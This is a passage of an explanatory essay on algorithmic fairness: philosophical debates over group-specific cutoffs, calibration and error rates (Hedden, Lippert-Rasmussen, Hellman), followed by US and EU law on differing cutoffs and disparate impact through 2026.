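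Hedden does think it is often better to help the disadvantaged group by means other than separate cutoffs. He compares the problem to congestion charges, which weigh more heavily on poor drivers. A city can keep the charge and cut those drivers' taxes instead of exempting them. In the same way, the scholarship fund could keep one cutoff and pay for tutoring in group B's schools. But Hedden accepts that such measures may be politically impossible or outside the decision maker's control. A fund that controls only its scholarships may have to choose between separate cutoffs and doing nothing for group B.

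### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's argument but doubt that it matters much in practice. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. Nobody can test a borrower or a defendant this way, so machine learning predicts what one person will do from data on many others. In a summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) concludes that the criteria might still be necessary for some such predictions.

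Hedden partly anticipates the objection. In another version of his example, an algorithm predicts something like loan default from people's features, with perfectly calibrated scores, and those people are then assigned to rooms at random. Even if the algorithm learned from other people's data, it would not treat anyone unfairly because of their room. However, if thousands of people were assigned at random, both rooms would almost certainly have similar scores and similar error rates. Large gaps between large groups need some other explanation, and for race that explanation may involve injustice. Hedden has shown that the criteria are not necessary for every possible pair of groups, but he has not ruled out a narrower requirement for groups with a history of mistreatment.

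Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues against the one criterion that Hedden keeps. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. A hiring committee judges each application without regard to sex and is right 90% of the time for both qualified and unqualified applicants.

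| Committee's verdict | Men | Of whom qualified | Women | Of whom qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 194 | 162 (84%) | 66 | 18 (27%) |
| Not qualified | 306 | 18 (6%) | 434 | 2 (0.5%) |

The error rates are equal, but a verdict of "qualified" is much stronger evidence that a man is qualified than that a woman is. A researcher who sent the committee identical applications under male and female names would find no bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks many people would agree that there is none. He can find no relevant difference between employers and courts, so he concludes that courts don't need calibrated scores to be fair either.

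He also reverses Long's argument about Filbert. An unqualified man whom the committee rejects would have had the same 10% chance of approval if he had been an equally unqualified woman. He therefore has no reason to wish he were a woman, though he might complain that a larger share of the approved women are unqualified.

Hedden, who already denies that yes-or-no verdicts need equal precision, could answer that the committee gives such verdicts, not probabilities. But the example also raises a problem for a single standard. Suppose the employer has 100 jobs. With a single cutoff on each candidate's chance of being qualified, all the jobs would go to men, because an approved man has an 84% chance and an approved woman 27%. A lottery among the 260 people the committee approved would give about 25 jobs to women. The employer could expect about 69 qualified hires from the lottery, compared with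 84 under the single cutoff.

Both rules hold everyone to one standard. The lottery applies it to the committee's verdict, and the single cutoff applies it to the probability that the applicant is qualified, with sex as part of the evidence. Some people who want one standard for everyone would choose the lottery, even though it passes over men with an 84% chance of being qualified in favour of women with a 27% chance. A defender of the single cutoff could reply that the employer should collect better evidence, such as results from a trial week, until sex no longer helps to predict who is qualified. Until then, anyone who wants equal treatment has to choose between the two standards.

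Lippert-Rasmussen argues that equalising error rates could serve fairness, but he does not recommend separate cutoffs in court. He adds that crime prevention and political legitimacy also matter.

### What unequal error rates can reveal

Northpointe defended COMPAS by pointing out that its scores meant the same thing for black and white defendants. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) objects that this concerns what a judge should believe, while fairness is mostly about what the judge does. Even a judge who knows exactly how likely a defendant is to be guilty still has to weigh the harm of a wrongful conviction against that of a wrongful acquittal. Criminal courts demand much stronger evidence than civil courts because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal.

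Hellman thinks fairness requires weighing false positives against false negatives in the same way for each group, so she looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's analysis, these rates were 44.9% and 28.0% for black defendants, a ratio of 1.6. For white defendants they were 23.5% and 47.7%, a ratio of 0.5. It looks as if the tool's designers worried more about missing dangerous people among black defendants and more about wrongly flagging harmless people among white defendants.

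Hellman then explains why this appearance can mislead. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, nearly all of them would be innocent. If police arrested only people against whom they had strong evidence, few would be innocent. A court could apply the same standard of proof to both sets and still produce very different ratios. So Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

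The suspicion gives a decision maker two things to investigate. The data may be inaccurate, as when arrests reflect policing as well as crime, or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. Hellman's example of the second is a parole board that knows victims of child abuse reoffend more often. If the board keeps a prisoner in jail longer because he was abused as a child, he suffers a second time for that abuse. She calls this compounding injustice, and thinks it gives the board a reason to hesitate even if its prediction is accurate.

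That is a reason to treat some people differently but, as with poverty, race is only a rough guide to which people. If the earlier wrong was bad schooling, the fund could lower the cutoff for applicants from bad schools instead. Hellman does not recommend separate cutoffs by race. She would rather make errors less harmful and scores more accurate, for instance by letting an algorithm use housing stability to predict reoffending only in the racial groups where it is informative.

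### Valuing representation directly

Even perfectly accurate scores don't settle who should get the scholarships. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* separates systematic errors in predictions about a group from allocations that conflict with distributive justice, and argues that the two problems need different solutions. Maximising the number of successes is also a view about distribution, since it counts every success equally. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might say that a degree does more good for a person who grew up poor, and count that person's degree as 1.5 successes.

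Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness build in the interests of decision makers, because they define bias as a departure from maximising profit. The single-cutoff standard fits this description when a lender uses it, since the rule that counts as fair is also the most profitable one. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

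Another option is to drop the constraint and state the trade-off. For the programme that pays for rides to court, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that the best allocation depends on how many court appearances people would give up for a more equal distribution of rides.

This approach also leads to group cutoffs, as it did for the trustees who counted each scholarship to group B as worth an extra fraction of a success. That bonus is the same for everyone in B, so B's cutoff is lower than A's by the size of the bonus. In the scholarship example, a bonus of 0.4 gives cutoffs of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, the same as under demographic parity. If the fund instead counts each success in B as 1.5 successes, the cutoffs can be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the same as under equal opportunity.

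A supporter of parity and a trustee who values representation can therefore agree on every decision. But they disagree about why group B should have a lower cutoff and how much lower it should be, so their decisions can differ when the pool changes. Suppose the fund has been using a bonus of 0.3, which gave each group 30 places, and better schools then raise 20 people in group B from 0.2 to 0.6.

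| Rule after the schools improve | Places for A | Places for B | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff, with a lottery at 0.6 | 35 | 25 | 44 |
| Demographic parity | 30 | 30 | 44 |
| Bonus of 0.3 for each place in B | 20 | 40 | 42 |

Parity now requires no sacrifice, while the fixed bonus gives B twice as many places as A. Trustees who want a representative class should shrink the bonus as B's share grows, but those who want to compensate for past injustice might keep it until they think they have done enough. Trustees who use a bonus have to say which of these goals they are pursuing, but outsiders can more easily check a criterion such as parity.

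People who weigh consequences also have to decide whose welfare counts. Hellman rejects a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to judge a risk tool by its total effect on a minority group, including the people it protects from crime. She gives the example of an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades. Less skilled men who never took the exam benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. Her example is persuasive about fairness between the people scored, but it doesn't show that a court should ignore the effects on everyone else when deciding whether to use the tool.

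### Is one cutoff neutral when scores are worse for one group?

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of success and 80 have a 10% chance. The decision maker knows everyone's chance in A. In B it knows only the average, so everyone gets a score of 26%. The scores are calibrated within each group, and the cutoff is the same for both.

With 20 places, all of them go to the strongest 20 people in A, and the 20 equally strong people in B get none. With 120 places, the strongest 20 people in A and everyone in B get places, while the other 80 people in A get none. The groups differ only in how accurately they were measured, and the budget determines which group benefits. When scores are more accurate for one group, a single cutoff can treat equally strong people differently even though it treats equal scores the same.

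Hellman considers a milder case, an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. She thinks the lower accuracy is not in itself unfair to men as a group, and that it matters whether the errors raise or lower their grades. A well-prepared man loses the chance to stand out, but she treats his complaint as a demand for a better test and doubts that anyone has a right to the best test available. Long gives such complaints more weight. He accepts that people may object if a procedure exposes them to more risk of error than necessary, or if someone chose a calibrated procedure to make their group worse off.

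Separate cutoffs are a poor remedy in the example. Splitting the 20 places equally gives each strong member of B a 10% chance of a place and cuts expected successes from 18 to 11.6. Better data would not reduce expected successes, so the strongest complaint is against a decision maker who could afford to measure B properly and didn't. If better data is out of reach, the choice is between wasting places and giving strong members of B no chance.

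Checking calibration by race does not settle the matter either, because everyone belongs to many groups. A score might be accurate on average for black applicants and still be too low for older black women. Someone can always divide people more finely, and only a perfect forecast is calibrated for every possible group.

### The person just below the higher cutoff

Under demographic parity, the fund rejects 70 people in group A. Sixty of them would have been rejected under the single cutoff too, but the other ten, all with a score of 0.6, would have received scholarships. Maya is one of those ten. Leo, in group B, has a score of 0.4 and gets a scholarship.

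Maya's complaint passes the test that Filbert's failed. She would have had a place with the same score in group B, so she has a reason to wish she were in that group. But this only shows that she is owed a justification, not that a score of 0.6 entitles her to a scholarship. She would not have received one under a single cutoff with 40 places either.

Whether the fund can justify its decision depends on its reason. Suppose it favours group B because that group's members went to worse schools. If Maya went to the same school as Leo, the reason applies to her as much as to him, and the fund has treated her unfairly by judging her by her group instead of her school. Suppose instead that the fund trains doctors, and group B's towns have too few doctors whom patients trust. This reason concerns what the fund's graduates will do, not what Maya deserves. If it is true, she is in much the same position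 as an applicant who loses a place to someone who speaks a rarer language. The fund would need evidence that favouring group B would give these towns more doctors whom patients trust, and the benefit would have to be worth the successes it gives up.

The complaint is more serious in detention. By the Broward County estimates, equalizing detention rates with the same number of beds would mean jailing about 55 white defendants in every 1,000 whom a single cutoff would release. Each could say that the court had jailed them to balance a statistic. The court would probably struggle to answer, since nobody thinks jailing more white people is good in itself.

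A court could instead leave some of its beds empty. It could keep the cutoff for white defendants, which detains 18% of them, and raise the cutoff for black defendants until it also detains 18%. Nobody would go to jail because of the criterion, and about 120 more people in every 1,000 would go free, though some of them would commit violent crimes. Long suspects that abolishing most pretrial detention would be fairer than any adjustment to it. Mayson (2019) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that courts should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. A defendant just past the lower cutoff would then get help he may not need, which is a much smaller wrong than jailing him needlessly.

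## When does the law allow different cutoffs?

US law forbids employers to set different cutoffs on a job test for people of different races or sexes. Congress passed this ban in 1991 to end a practice of the federal Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers. Among the rules for other kinds of decisions, some bar different cutoffs, some also bar using race or sex to calculate a score, and a few restrict even collecting such data for an audit.

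### The test that ranked people within groups

In the 1980s, the Employment Service referred many job seekers in order of their results on the General Aptitude Test Battery. Ranking by raw scores would have put few black or Hispanic applicants near the top, so the Service converted each raw score to a percentile within the applicant's own group, with separate tables for black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else. In one family of jobs, the 70th percentile corresponded to a raw score of 283 for a black applicant and 327 for a white applicant. An office that referred everyone at or above that percentile was using those two raw scores as cutoffs.

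A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the practice in 1989. The committee's *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* compared several rules, assuming that 20% of majority applicants were referred and that minority applicants scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on average.

| How the Service ranks applicants | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with job performance |
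|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4% | 0.22 |
| Percentiles within each group | 20% | 0.20 |
| Scores adjusted so that equally good workers have equal chances | 19% | 0.20 |

Under the committee's assumptions, the benefit of using the test is proportional to the correlation, so using percentiles within groups kept about nine tenths of the benefit. Some data suggested that the test slightly overestimated black workers' performance. If so, the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18, a loss of about a fifth.

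The rule in the last row has much the same goal as Cole's equal opportunity model. It adds back a share 1 − ρ² of the gap between the groups' average scores, where ρ is the test's correlation with performance. When ρ is 0.3, that share is 91%, which is why the last two rows are so similar. The adjustment would be zero if the test predicted performance perfectly.

The committee also considered a group-blind rule, which refers people chosen at random from those above a minimum score. This rule lost much more accuracy than the adjusted scores did and still referred far fewer minority applicants.

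The committee favoured adjusting scores because a weak test makes many mistakes, and wrongful rejections fall mostly on the group with lower scores. In a study of 136 carpenters, half of the black carpenters whose supervisors rated them good workers had failed the test, compared with 15% of the white ones. But among those who passed, 38% of the black carpenters were poor workers, compared with 13% of the white ones. The test was therefore unfair to black carpenters by the standard of equal opportunity, but to white carpenters by that of predictive parity.

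The committee recommended keeping the adjustments and disclosing them. Employers had received the percentiles without learning an applicant's group, and the Service had not told applicants that it compared them only with their own group. The committee called that deceptive. It wanted employers to see each person's group percentile and their chance of being a better-than-average worker. Someone in the middle of the black group had a 40% chance, compared with 44% in the middle of the Hispanic group and 50% in the middle of the remaining group. If the Service referred the top half of each group, these figures would be the group cutoffs on a probability scale.

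The committee also suggested referring everyone who qualified under either raw scores or group percentiles. In its example, an employer with two jobs asks to see four people. The Service would refer three white applicants and one black applicant using raw scores, or one white and three black applicants using group percentiles. Under the combined plan, it refers six people, so nobody loses a referral. This works because the Service can make more referrals, but the employer must still choose two people for the jobs.

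William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, regarded the percentiles as intentional racial discrimination. Congress banned them two years after the committee reported, with almost no opposition. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars anyone who uses a test to choose or refer people for jobs from using "different cutoff scores" for people of different races, colours, religions, sexes or national origins. It also bars them from adjusting the scores or otherwise changing the results on those grounds.

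The section therefore bars group cutoffs and group adjustments to the score. Read literally, it bars even adjustments that make scores more accurate, such as a correction for a test that overestimates one group's performance. It does not stop an employer from comparing results by group in an audit. It is less clear whether a model that ranks job applications counts as an employment-related test. Even if the model does not count, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids treating applicants differently because of race or sex.

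Courts have allowed different cutoffs for men and women in some physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court considered an FBI fitness test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. It held that different standards are lawful if they require the same level of fitness from both sexes.

### Government decisions and university admissions

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution limits state and local governments, and the same principle applies to the federal government. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that it has a compelling reason and that the classification goes no further than that reason requires.

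Group cutoffs rarely pass this test. The University of Michigan once guaranteed admission to applicants with at least 100 points and gave 20 points to every applicant from an under-represented minority. Those applicants therefore needed only 80 points from other factors, while everyone else needed 100. The Supreme Court struck the system down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), though it still let universities weigh race as one factor in reviewing each applicant.

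*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) largely ended that practice too. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts could not measure goals such as training future leaders, and that the programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina had no end point. He also rejected the claim that race only ever helped applicants, because "College admissions are zero-sum." The fund's 60 scholarships are zero-sum as well. Applicants may still describe how race has affected their lives, but a university has to judge them on their individual experience, not their race.

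Harvard is private, but it receives federal money, so it falls under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Supreme Court reads as setting the same standard as the Equal Protection Clause. A scholarship fund that receives no federal money may still be barred from using different cutoffs for different races, because an 1866 law prohibits racial discrimination in private contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on that law to block the Fearless Fund's grant contest, which was open only to businesses owned by black women.

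Race-specific cutoffs for pretrial detention would also face strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court accepts race-based remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, but a gap in detention rates does not by itself prove such discrimination. A court that used race to make its risk scores more accurate would face the same test, even with a single cutoff.

Courts apply a less demanding test to classifications by sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores that took sex into account, because including sex made the scores more accurate. The defendant had argued that the use of sex violated due process, but had not brought an equal protection claim.

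Accuracy is a weaker defence in employment. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not require women to pay more into a pension plan, even though women live longer on average. Lending law is stricter about data. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations bar lenders from using race or sex to judge an applicant, and generally from asking about them, with exceptions such as home mortgages. As a result, lenders can struggle to measure race and sex gaps in their own decisions.

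### Unequal results under one cutoff

An employer with one cutoff for everyone can still break the law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a diploma or a general intelligence test for jobs where neither predicted performance. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately. Lawyers call this effect disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group.

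Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

Under federal agencies' Uniform Guidelines of 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of a disparity. If the scholarship fund were filling 60 jobs with its single cutoff, group B's selection rate would be only 50% of A's. But section 106 would bar the fund from using separate test cutoffs to close the gap.

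New Haven, Connecticut, faced this problem in 2003, when it tested firefighters for promotion. On the lieutenant's exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

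In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court sided with the firefighters, holding that an employer may discard test results because of race only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. The Court reasoned that if section 106 forbids an employer to rescore a test by race, discarding the test to change the racial balance must be unlawful too. It also said that the city could not have grouped similar scores into bands after seeing the results to help minority candidates. But before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

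The third step of a disparate impact case is hard for a worker to win when scores are accurate. Any other way of filling the fund's 60 places would have fewer expected successes, so no alternative that selects more people from group B is equally effective. The worker would have to show that the scores are poor or that other information would predict better. This may be possible in practice. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that many different models often predict almost equally well but produce different disparities. They want the law to make companies search for the least discriminatory one.

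### Disparate impact law in December 2026

The Trump administration has withdrawn most federal support for disparate impact claims. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, which cover programmes that receive federal money. The Transportation Department rescinded part of its civil rights rules in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July, and will now treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

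The change for employers came in an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make race-based decisions to avoid it. To prevent this, it reads three limits into the law.

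- Tests and other common requirements count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.
- The worker must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The worker must also prove that an alternative would serve the employer just as well, including on cost.

On this reading, a reasonably predictive score with a single cutoff would almost always be lawful, whatever the gap in selection rates.

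*Ricci* supports part of the argument, since New Haven did discard a test because of race. But the 1991 Act already forbids group cutoffs, the most direct way of matching selection rates. The first limit is also hard to reconcile with the Act. Congress said it wanted "business necessity" to mean what it had meant in *Griggs* and other decisions before 1989, and in *Griggs* the Court demanded evidence that a requirement was related to job performance.

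Disparate impact claims remain possible. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not change Title VII or end private lawsuits or claims under state law. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that the opinion binds only the EEOC. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Title VII's disparate impact rules are constitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection", and the Court has not yet settled the question for employment.

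The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda set a target of November 2026 for a final rule, to take effect in January 2027. The three steps would remain in the statute even without the Guidelines.

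### Adjusting the model instead of the cutoff

If an organisation can't use group cutoffs, it might train a model with a fairness requirement and then apply one cutoff to everyone. Legal scholars disagree about whether this counts as disparate treatment.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), read *Ricci* as a reason to design for fairness from the start, because changing a model's results after seeing them is legally riskier. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* concerned people who had already studied for and taken an exam. An employer that audits its model, finds a problem and uses a better model for future applicants does not take away anyone's results. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim added that no applicant has a right to the model that favours them.

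Kim's argument is strongest when the new model predicts as well as the old one. It is weaker when a fairness penalty makes the model favour people who resemble group B, which Lipton and colleagues consider a covert use of group membership. In that case, avoiding group cutoffs may be legally safer even though it gives up more successes than using them would.

The Office of Legal Counsel would not accept that distinction, because it considers a rule that ignores race to be intentional discrimination if the rule's purpose is to change the racial balance. Courts have not always agreed. A selective public high school in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the top students at each middle school, partly to increase diversity. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear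 the case. The Office of Legal Counsel cites Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from that refusal.

Hellman defends some uses of race within a model. She notes that the law does not treat every use of race as suspect, since police may search for someone whose description includes race. She argues that a model may similarly use race to learn which facts predict well in each group. Her argument is plausible for training and testing. But if the finished model uses race to weight each fact, two applicants of different races with identical records can get different scores, which section 106 appears to forbid for job tests.

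Jason Bent concluded in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that the law left room for race-aware model design, partly because Supreme Court decisions of 1979 and 1987 allowed some voluntary affirmative action by employers. The law now leaves less room. The Office of Legal Counsel questions whether those decisions are still good law, and in June 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its guidelines on such plans. Employers can no longer cite those guidelines as a good-faith defence for new actions (DirectEmployers, 2026). Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang proposed in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that governments tie adjustments to documented past discrimination. That fits better with the remedies the Supreme Court still accepts, but it requires evidence about the particular institution and would not justify equal selection rates in general.

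### European rules

European Union law lets employers favour an under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified, but they cannot do so automatically. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen, Germany, that always chose the woman over an equally qualified man in fields where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, the court accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia because it allowed an exception when reasons specific to a male candidate favoured him. Employers have to assess every candidate individually and objectively.

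In *Abrahamsson* (2000), however, the Court rejected a lower standard for one sex. A Swedish rule required universities to choose a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex, unless the difference in qualifications was very large.

Suppose the scholarship fund's places were jobs and group B were women. With 50 places, 20 people at 0.6 would tie for the last ten places, and a lottery would give women 15 of the 50 on average. Preferring women in the tie could raise that to as many as 20, and the employer would expect 38 successes either way. With 60 places, there would be no tie at the cutoff, so the preference would change nothing. Demographic parity would require choosing people at 0.4 over people at 0.6, which *Abrahamsson* rules out. An employer that measures qualifications coarsely has more ties, and so more opportunities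 to favour one sex.

The Court has also restricted the use of sex in a score. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on risk statistics.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concerns the data used to build and check models. EU data protection law generally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. These providers may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the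 exception to other AI systems.

The exception does not make group cutoffs lawful, because equality law still governs the decisions. It also suits audits and retraining better than group cutoffs, which require knowing every new applicant's group.
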